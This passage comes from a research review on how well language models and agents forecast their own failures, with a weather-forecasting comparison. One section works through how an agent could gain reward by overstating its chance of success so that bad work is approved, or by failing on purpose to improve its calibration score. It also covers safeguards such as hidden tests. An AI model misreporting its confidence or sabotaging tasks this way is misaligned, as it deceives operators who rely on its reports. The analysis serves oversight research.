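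Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer open models with their versions from before the later training. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the later training raised accuracy but also raised the average expected calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. The total increase ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. The models with later training were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of reading token probabilities.

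One likely cause of overconfidence is the reward model, a network that stands in for human raters during RLHF. Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct, so a language model trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

The researchers also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence was higher by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". Moving the answer into the user's message lowered calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. This remedy takes almost no extra work, but the researchers asked about all four options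 for every question, and three of the four were wrong. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers confidence improves calibration, even if it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Frontier models in 2026

The best models' stated confidence is now fairly informative on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,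 one of the newest models, scored worst at 0.367. Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones.

One volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question, and got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, however. Relative to their base rates, the volunteer's confidence was more informative than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143, and its skill against that base rate is about 0.28. The volunteer got 70.5% right, which gives a base-rate score of 0.208 and a skill of about 0.5. Part of any skill on this test comes from recognising the questions that can't be answered, which is easier than finding one's own mistakes in a calculation.

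A model that states 98% confidence in every answer will appear calibrated on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several frontier models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right. Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% right. In a harder test, agents had to search folders of financial documents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to between 79% and 83%. Sánchez reports that confidence in this test was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

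The gap was much larger for research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), with proofs checked in the language Lean. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always stating 50% and the 0.09 for always stating the true success rate.

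The selection of problems probably widened the gap. If a forecaster's estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates above 50% will include many it has overrated. A well-calibrated forecaster would allow for this, but the result doesn't show how the model would have done on problems someone else chose.

The ranking still had an AUROC of 0.714 and would have helped a mathematician choose which problems to start with. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, and five (7%) of the other 70. The AUROC is uncertain, however, because there were only nine successes and they were not independent. One argument settled two linked problems, and another settled three.

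### Agents asked before, during and after a task

Agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Their failures are more serious than a wrong answer to a short question, so an early warning would be more useful.

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above its actual success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters. Only the Claude family improved with capability, in both overconfidence and AUROC, but most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

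A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code lost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt. After repeated failures, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost nothing.

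Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve during this experiment. The model earned more because it began to decline the contracts it ranked least likely to succeed, whereas a model that accepts every contract makes no use of its ranking. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given the chances of success they stated, and their losses came from overestimating those chances.

The third experiment gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, and asked for a new estimate of success after every command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the tasks they would fail caught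 up. Models that reasoned at length forecast no better than the others. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing the work than after the first command.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates at each stage on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy estimated the chance of success from the task alone, from part of the work, or from the finished code changes. The second copy could read the project's files but not run tests. In one version, its prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average forecast, with AUROC in brackets.

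| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
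| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Gemini 3 Pro forecast a 77% chance of success for finished work that succeeded 22% of the time. Before starting the work, it forecast 99% on average, so its forecasts could differ very little from task to task.

Forecasts fell during the work, but by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Stopping an attempt when confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful and failing attempts alike. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's forecast was even below its actual success rate. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that confidence rose during the work in Claude Sonnet models. Barkan's team questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy. The two studies also used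 different tasks and models, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in the standard review afterwards, even though the reviewer has more information. With only 100 tasks, the differences are well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The researchers suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need to find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and raised the estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

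Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program would discard the new data and gave the repair 25%, and it failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates as much on good repairs as on bad ones, so it didn't help distinguish them, and fitting a correction to past results calibrated the forecasts better. For the other two models, estimates fell more on bad repairs, but these differences could be due to chance. The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard one.

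More recent results come from tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary asked three models for their chance of success before each task, then measured their actual success rates over up to 32 attempts. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest open models on such tasks, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer.

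| Model | TBLite: actual success | TBLite: overestimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than their success rates fell. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

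GLM-5.2's forecasts were the best of the three, with a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But always predicting GLM-5.2's average success rate would have scored about 0.20, which is slightly better.

The models could still judge finished work well enough to be useful. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task, one at a time, and kept the highest-scoring attempt. A random choice would succeed 42.0% of the time and a perfect one 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B's own scores raised success to 54.2%, and GLM-5.2's raised it to 64.6%. The choice depends only on which attempt scores highest, so the scores can help even if they are all too high.

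### Training a model to forecast its own result

Developers can also reward a model for accurate estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent wrote an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

The training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and gives credit for doing better than the average of those attempts. Here each round used four tasks with six attempts at each, for 120 rounds. When an attempt ended, its outcome Y was 1 for success or 0 for failure, and every step in it received the score

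1 − (c − Y)²,

which is one minus the Brier score. The credit for a step was

(Y − average Y for the task) + (r − average r for the task),

where r is that score plus some smaller terms, including 0.2 for writing the confidence in the right format. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, an agent earns most from that score by stating its true chance of success.

Hathidara compared four versions of this reward with a control that rewarded success and the right format but not calibration. Over all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 with the four versions, but didn't fall in the control. Much of this drop came from learning the base rate, since only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts and average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence. It rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and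 0.790, compared with 0.708 for the control. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

The AUROC over all steps is misleading because successful attempts end early, while failed ones can continue until they run out of steps. For example, if one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and four fail after 50, every step after the tenth belongs to a failure. A baseline that uses only the step number, and predicts a lower chance of success at later steps, then has an AUROC of 0.90. In Hathidara's tests, this baseline matched or beat every trained version over all steps. Over the first three steps, which nearly all attempts reach, it scored 0.50, so the trained agents' gains there can't come from counting steps.

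Most of the gain came from telling tasks apart. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC of early forecasts showed no clear improvement over the untrained agent's 0.606. The trained agent's forecasts could therefore help an operator choose which tasks to give it, but not notice that one attempt at a task was going worse than another. In a second text game, TextWorld, early forecasts did get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. These results come from small models and a single training run for each reward, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would work on frontier agents.

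### When reward or approval depends on the estimate

Some operators may want to approve an agent's work automatically when its stated chance of success is high. Current estimates are too inaccurate for this, even if the agent has no reason to distort them. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, approving every repair that the standard review rated at least 70% likely to succeed would have let through 72% of the failed repairs. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced this share to 45%.

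Training a model on its estimates could make them more accurate, but the Brier score rewards honesty only if the estimate doesn't affect the rest of the model's reward. Stating a chance of c when the true chance is p lowers the expected reward from the Brier score by (c − p)². Suppose the operator approves work when the stated chance is at least 0.8, and approval adds 0.1 to the reward. A model with a true chance of 0.6 loses 0.04 on average by stating 0.8 but gains 0.1 from approval, so exaggerating increases its expected reward. The same holds for any true chance between about 0.48 and 0.8.

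Small additions to the reward can have a similar effect. One of Hathidara's versions added 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. An agent with probability p of success then maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p. If its chance of success is 5%, it should state 18%.

An agent could also raise its calibration score by making its own failure certain. With a 50% chance of success, an honest agent scores 0.75 on average, whereas one that fails on purpose and states 0 scores 1. A reward for success works against this. If success earns 1 and the calibration score has weight w, failing on purpose earns w, while trying earns

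p + w[1 − p(1 − p)].

Trying earns more than failing on purpose whenever w(1 − p) is less than 1, where w is the weight and p is the agent's chance of success. This is always true if w is 1 or less and p is above zero. With a weight of 3 and a 50% chance of success, failing on purpose earns 3 and trying earns 2.75. Hathidara used a weight of 1, and success rates stayed about the same.

These calculations show which behaviour would earn more reward, but they aren't observations of how agents behave. The evidence that training distorts confidence comes from ordinary RLHF, where reward models give higher scores to responses that sound confident. This distortion can occur without any intention to mislead.

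Some evidence also connects models' stated estimates to what they do. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's estimate predicted nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline a contract. However, the model wrote the estimate before the decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the estimate.

It is not known whether a capable agent would deliberately misstate its chances of success to get bad work approved. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their work didn't address deception, and none of the later studies described here tested for it. An agent can selectively hide its bad work only if it knows which work is bad, and the low AUROCs on software tasks suggest that the agents tested so far often could not tell. Training agents to estimate their chances better would make honest estimates more useful, but it would also remove that obstacle to deception.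 An operator can reduce the risk by scoring estimates only against outcomes that the agent can't influence, such as hidden tests, and by checking a random sample of the work that the agent rated highly.

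## Which predictors add information when tested on the same cases

AUROC can score an agent's stated chance of success, a probe, or the agreement among ten answers. Users can't just choose the predictor with the highest published score, because the scores come from different questions, models and definitions of failure. It is more useful to test whether a predictor improves a forecast that already uses all the simpler ones.

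### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests limit the AUROC a predictor can reach. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports an AUROC of 0.605 for agreement among Gemma-3-12B's answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. The model got 38.6% right. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew 18.1% of the answers, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Under that assumption, the highest AUROC that agreement could have reached was 0.735. The reported 0.605 is about 45% of the way from 0.5 to that maximum, which is equivalent to about 0.72 on a test without lucky guesses, where the maximum is 1.

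A model's accuracy also affects a predictor's AUROC. Reasoning before answering greatly raised the AUROC of Deg for Ou and colleagues' small model in mathematics, but the model also went from getting almost no answers right to getting most of them right, so the two AUROCs were measured on very different sets of failures. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found that reasoning slightly lowered the AUROC of agreement for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.952 to 0.918.

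Studies define failure differently too. Kirin checked 2,400 answers to school mathematics problems and found that the original marking had counted 747 right answers as wrong, mostly because answers were limited to 224 tokens. A predictor could score well on such labels by recognising which answers would be long.

Comparing two predictors on the same answers can still be unfair if they are measured in different contexts. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews published comparisons of verbalised confidence with token probabilities and checks, among other things, whether each paper says that both came from the same context. Context matters because, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed, a model is more confident in an answer that appears in its own reply than in one that appears in the user's message.

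### Jewson's test: forecasting with and without spread

Stephen Jewson, who worked for a company that models financial risk, wanted temperature forecasts for pricing weather derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on the weather. Pricing them requires the whole distribution of possible temperatures. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* (2003), Jewson tested whether using ensemble spread makes the forecast of that distribution more accurate. He used ECMWF forecasts of the daily average temperature at London's Heathrow airport for every day of 2002, with 51 ensemble members and lead times of one to ten days.

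Jewson first removed the usual seasonal changes, then turned each ensemble into a normal distribution with mean α + βm, where m is the ensemble mean and the constants α and β correct it using past errors. Four versions of the forecast differed in how they set the standard deviation from the ensemble spread, s.

| Standard deviation | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Uncertainty is the same every day | Better than the long-term average at every lead time |
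| s | Spread equals uncertainty | Worse than γ at every lead time, and worse than the long-term average at one and two days |
| δs | Spread is right apart from a constant factor | Worse than γ at most lead times |
| γ + δs | Part of the uncertainty is constant and part follows the spread | Slightly better than γ on the data used for fitting, but no better on new data |

The score was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the observed temperature. A narrow distribution scores higher than a wide one when the forecast is close and lower when it is far off.

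The last version has both an offset, γ, and a slope, δ, because the average size of the spread and the size of its daily changes may need different corrections. Suppose the average spread is 2 degrees, the offset is 1 and the slope is 0.6, which is about the slope Jewson found for most lead times. The forecast uncertainty is then 2.2 degrees on an average day and 2.8 degrees on a day when the spread is 3. A version with only a multiplying factor would need a factor of 1.1 to match the average day, but it would exaggerate the change in uncertainty on the other day, giving 3.3 degrees.

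The slope was significantly different from zero at every lead time, so spread did contain information about the size of the error, but that information was of very little use. Before calibration, the spread's day-to-day standard deviation was between 20% and 50% of its mean. *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* (Jewson, 2004) found that after calibration, the forecast uncertainty varied by only 5% to 20% of its mean. If the true uncertainty varied by 20%, knowing its exact value each day would raise the average log-likelihood by about 0.04 compared with using the best constant value. Cutting a constant error by 4% would bring the same gain. If the uncertainty varied by only 5%, the equivalent cut would be 0.25%.

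Jewson fitted the constants on half the year and forecast the other half. The versions with and without spread were almost indistinguishable, but letting the corrections vary with the season greatly improved the forecasts. Jewson therefore advised users to ignore the spread until someone showed that it helped.

This is also why Jewson objected to judging spread by its correlation with error. Spread could follow every rise and fall in the true uncertainty and still be nearly useless if that uncertainty hardly changed. Houtekamer's formula partly covers this case, since it caps the correlation at about 0.25 when the uncertainty varies by 20%. But neither a correlation nor its statistical significance shows how much using spread will improve the final forecast.

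The result comes from one airport, one year and an ensemble that is now more than two decades old. When six months of data were held out for testing, only six remained for fitting, and ECMWF may have changed its model during the year. Jewson could not tell whether the real uncertainty varied little or the ensemble tracked it badly. Spread may also be more useful for forecasts of rain, wind or extreme temperatures.

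Meteorologists nevertheless adopted the regression with an offset and a slope. They now call it nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, or ensemble model output statistics, and have extended it from temperature to wind, rain and seasonal forecasts. Jewson and two colleagues, who introduced it, did report better scores than a regression on the ensemble mean alone. But its popularity doesn't measure how much spread adds, because the regression also corrects the mean and the average uncertainty.

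Later evidence on spread is mixed. Van Schaeybroeck's results for the upper air over Europe were consistent with a perfect ensemble, whereas Hopson and colleagues' simple rainfall model did about as well as spread. Hopson's 2014 paper found that statistical correction can remove information from the spread, so a poor result after calibration may be partly due to the calibration. A modern ensemble may do better than the one Jewson tested, but measuring the improvement would require comparing results with and without its spread.

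### A probe against simpler explanations

The same test works when the outcome is whether an answer is right or wrong. An analyst fits one classifier on the simple predictors and another on those plus the new one, then compares the two on held-out questions. In version 4 of *Operational Proto-Introspection* (November 2026), Kirin did this for a probe.

The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It wrote four answers to each question in an artificial logic task. Each question gives a few facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

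In earlier versions of the paper, the probe could use everything before the line that gives the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of the answers with a readable result already contained the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may have been checking answers instead of forecasting whether they would be correct. In the new test, the probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out answers that already contained a conclusion.

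On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, based on the probabilities of the same 48 tokens. However, puzzles that need longer proofs are harder, and the probe might only be detecting those puzzles. Proof length and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore specified a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 further questions, all from the two hardest levels. The simple predictors now included six facts about each question, such as its length, the number of rules and the proof length.

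| Test | Simple predictors | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token confidence only | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| School mathematics, with problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 |

In the first two rows, the combined score equals the probe's because the fitting method gave the simple predictors almost no weight among 24,576 activation values. Kirin corrected this for the other two rows, where the probe added 0.053 and 0.059. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the second set's test group had only 59 wrong answers. The simple predictors also had some unfair advantage, because one of the six question features was the correct option, which a user wouldn't know. Even so, the probe's apparent contribution fell from 0.153 to 0.053 on the same questions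 once the comparison included question difficulty.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs from the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the simple predictors. The probe therefore detects something about the particular attempt as well as the question.

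The probe seems to detect how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest. A classifier based on counts of words and characters in the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 75% on the 73 pairs, so someone without access to activations could have gotten the same information from the visible text.

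Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps once all four answers are finished. The simple predictors then included each answer's length, its token probabilities and how many of the other answers agreed with it. Adding the probe made no measurable difference to the accuracy-rejection curve on either the logic puzzles or school mathematics. Among answers that all the others agreed with, the probe still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, but only 36 of the 211 wrong answers were in that group. Ranking the group's answers with that AUROC instead of by chance would raise the overall AUROC by only about 0.03, even if no other predictor could separate them. The probe's main advantage is that its forecast is available after 48 tokens, before the model has finished a single answer.

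A probe that used the complete text of finished answers also showed no clear advantage over simple features in picking the best of four. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line picked a right one 35 times. For most of these questions, at least one answer had no readable result, and avoiding such answers was often enough to pick a right one. On 32 questions where every answer had a readable result, the probe was right 27 times and the selector 24, too small a difference to settle which is better.

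These results come from one small model and a narrow, artificial task. The comparison between answers to the same question was inconclusive on school mathematics, where the probe ranked the right answer higher 53% of the time, and on a related version of the model, where it did so 57% of the time. A larger model, or a task with more varied mistakes, could give a different result.

### Assessors, probes, samples and stated confidence on the same questions

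Few studies compare assessors that use only the question with measures of the assessed model's own confidence. PredictaBoard compares assessors only with one another. The broadest comparison is by Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2024), who trained assessors to predict language models' results on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. The assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, according to *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025). In the earlier test on data wrangling, GPT-3's token probabilities predicted success slightly better than the assessor did.

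If the BIG-bench comparison pools the tasks, some of the assessor's advantage could come from data on which tasks a model usually fails, as in the general-scales study. The model doesn't have this data about itself. Both studies also used models that are several generations old, so the result may not hold for newer models whose confidence is more informative.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence, a probe and agreement among ten sampled answers. The comparison covers five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics. All three predictors were available for 842 test cases, of which the models got 28% right. Forecasting a 28% chance of success for every case would give a Brier score of 0.202, which is the baseline for the skill scores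 in the last column.

| Predictor | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

Resolution measures how far success rates differ between groups of cases with different forecasts, so higher is better. Agreement had the worst calibration of the three predictors, but it had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score. Ranking the predictors by calibration error alone would have given the wrong order, because stated confidence was well calibrated mainly by staying close to the base rate.

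The probe did only slightly worse than agreement, even though Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be right. It also needed no samples to make its predictions. All three sets of probabilities include a separate correction for each combination of model and question set, so part of their skill may come from some combinations being easier than others. A forecaster who knew only each combination's success rate would share that part.

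Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probes with word counts. On factual questions, the probe's AUROC first passed 0.65 at a very early layer, where it beat word counts in only two of 11 combinations. At its best layer, it beat them in all 11, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. The researchers chose the best of 21 layers using the same questions, which makes the probe's lead look larger than it would be on new ones. As in Kirin's tests, much of what a probe detects can also be found in the question itself.

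Stated confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and for a choice between answering and passing, with two points deducted for a wrong answer. Rank correlations among the three responses were only −0.07 to 0.25. In 87% of cases the models stated a number of at least 90, yet they passed on more than a quarter of those questions. The results of a comparison that uses a single prompt therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

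Other studies also find that probes usually do better than stated confidence on small open models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters in which probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. These models gave nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, although that comparison used the best layer for each probe. These results don't show whether probes would also do better on frontier models, which state more varied and more accurate probabilities.

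Which predictor does best can depend on the score used and on whether the probabilities have been corrected. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested two probes and four measures based on a model's outputs. Before correction, a small neural network had the lowest calibration error and a linear probe had the best Brier score. After a standard correction fitted to past results, the output-based measures became much more competitive on calibration, and the linear probe was only slightly ahead on the Brier score.

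Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may also help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Wang (2026) had 12 models rate themselves on confidence and six other scales across 38 tasks. In most settings, their ratings of the effort a task required and of their own ability predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort was the most informative rating for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were the most informative for recalling facts. An effort rating resembles an estimate of difficulty, so its advantage may come more from reflecting how hard the question is than from insight into the particular answer.

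### What a combination can add

A predictor with a low AUROC can still improve a better one if it separates cases that the better one can't. For example, when half of a model's errors are too consistent for agreement to detect, the AUROC of agreement can't exceed 0.75. If a second predictor separates the consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.7, a combination that uses it only for those cases can reach 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.85. The gain is much smaller when consistent errors are rare, as in Kirin's puzzles.

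A low correlation between two predictors does not show that they will combine well. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, uncorrected stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the probe. This could be because the two carry different information or because one of them is noise. Fitting the forecast with and without each predictor can distinguish these cases.

Stated confidence seems to add information in models that reason before answering. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) combined it with agreement among sampled answers for three such models on 17 tasks. With only two samples, the combination raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and did better than either predictor alone with many more samples. Further samples added less and less. The gains were largest in mathematics.

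Del and colleagues also found that agreement did worse than stated confidence when there were few samples, the reverse of what Ghosh and colleagues found. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so many questions get the same score. Ghosh and colleagues used ten samples, and their models were small and did not have the same training in long reasoning. Someone who can sample only two or three answers has more reason to ask for a stated confidence than someone who can sample ten.

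*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of predictors on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the text that the models returned. One predictor, called geometry, measures how close the reasoning comes to each possible answer. The model works on a multiple-choice question without seeing the options. Software turns overlapping 30-word stretches of its reasoning into embeddings, then measures the distance between the second-to-last stretch's embedding and that of each option. The closest option becomes the answer, and its lead over the others gives the confidence.

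The second predictor, coverage, uses another model to judge whether the system can reach the right answer at all, and mainly reflects the question's difficulty. The third is the system's stated confidence. Across 18 combinations of test and models, coverage added information to the other two predictors in all 18, geometry in 16 and stated confidence in six. All three together beat the best single predictor in 17. On six multiple-choice settings, the three combined had a median AUROC of 0.78 with four samples, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight samples, at a similar total cost.

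Part of that gain comes from a change in the answers, because geometry is used both to select an answer and to forecast whether it is correct. When both methods forecast whether the answer selected by agreement was correct, the median gain on a set of open-ended tests was 0.06. Adding predictors did not always help. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, geometry scored 0.750 alone and 0.727 when combined with four measures of agreement and variation.

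*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports one of the most demanding tests of a probe. The starting forecast already used stated confidence, the model's verdict on its own answer, average token probability and a success estimate from 20 samples. Adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The target was whether the model's second answer was right, after a chance to revise the first, so the result may not apply to ordinary questions. Still, it shows that a probe can add information even when repeated samples are available, although the gain was small because the other predictors were already very good.

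Similarly, in weather forecasting, Jewson found that past errors predicted how the errors on different days of a forecast were related better than the ensemble did, but a mixture of about 80% past errors and 20% ensemble was better than either alone. The best weight for a useful predictor can be small, and it can only be estimated from past outcomes.

### The predictors compared

The table shows each predictor's most informative comparison with at least one alternative on the same cases. An empty cell means no fair comparison with another kind of predictor is available. The data differ from one comparison to the next, so the table does not rank the predictors.

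| Predictor | Information needed | When available | Extra cost | Best same-data evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | Members' forecasts and a record of past errors | After the ensemble has run | Dozens of model runs | Jewson: a significant relationship at Heathrow, but no gain over constant uncertainty on new data | All members share an error |
| Disagreement among samples | Text of several answers | After several answers | Ten times the generation for ten answers | Ghosh and colleagues: Brier score of 0.147, against 0.152 for a probe and 0.171 for stated confidence | Every sample has the same wrong answer |
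| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the model | During or after one answer | Almost none | *Why Don't You Know?*: AUROC of 0.78, against 0.79 for semantic entropy | Varied wording looks like doubt about the facts |
| Assessor | The question and many marked answers | Before the model runs | Marking answers, then very little | Schellaert and colleagues: better than the models' own confidence on over 100 tasks | New kinds of question, or a new version of the model |
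| Probe | Activations and marked answers | Once the model has read the question | Marking answers, then very little | *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*: AUROC up from 0.915 to 0.934 when added to four other predictors | Detects question difficulty more than the particular error; transfers poorly to new subjects |
| Model's forecast before an attempt | A prompt | Before the answer | One short reply | | Overestimates success, as Barkan and colleagues found for every model tested |
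| Confidence stated with the answer | A prompt | With the answer | A few tokens | Del and colleagues: with two samples, beats agreement alone at much larger budgets | Nearly the same high number for right and wrong answers; changes with the prompt |
| Model's judgement of a finished answer | The answer and a second prompt | After the answer | One more reply, sometimes a long one | Farquhar and colleagues: less accurate than semantic entropy on claims in biographies | Accepts work that looks plausible |

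## Using failure forecasts to answer, check or decline

A failure forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does with an answer. Weather forecasters have a simple model for such decisions, dating from the early twentieth century. For example, a council can pay to grit its roads before a cold night, whether or not ice then forms, or leave them ungritted and pay for the accidents if it does.

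### The cost-loss rule

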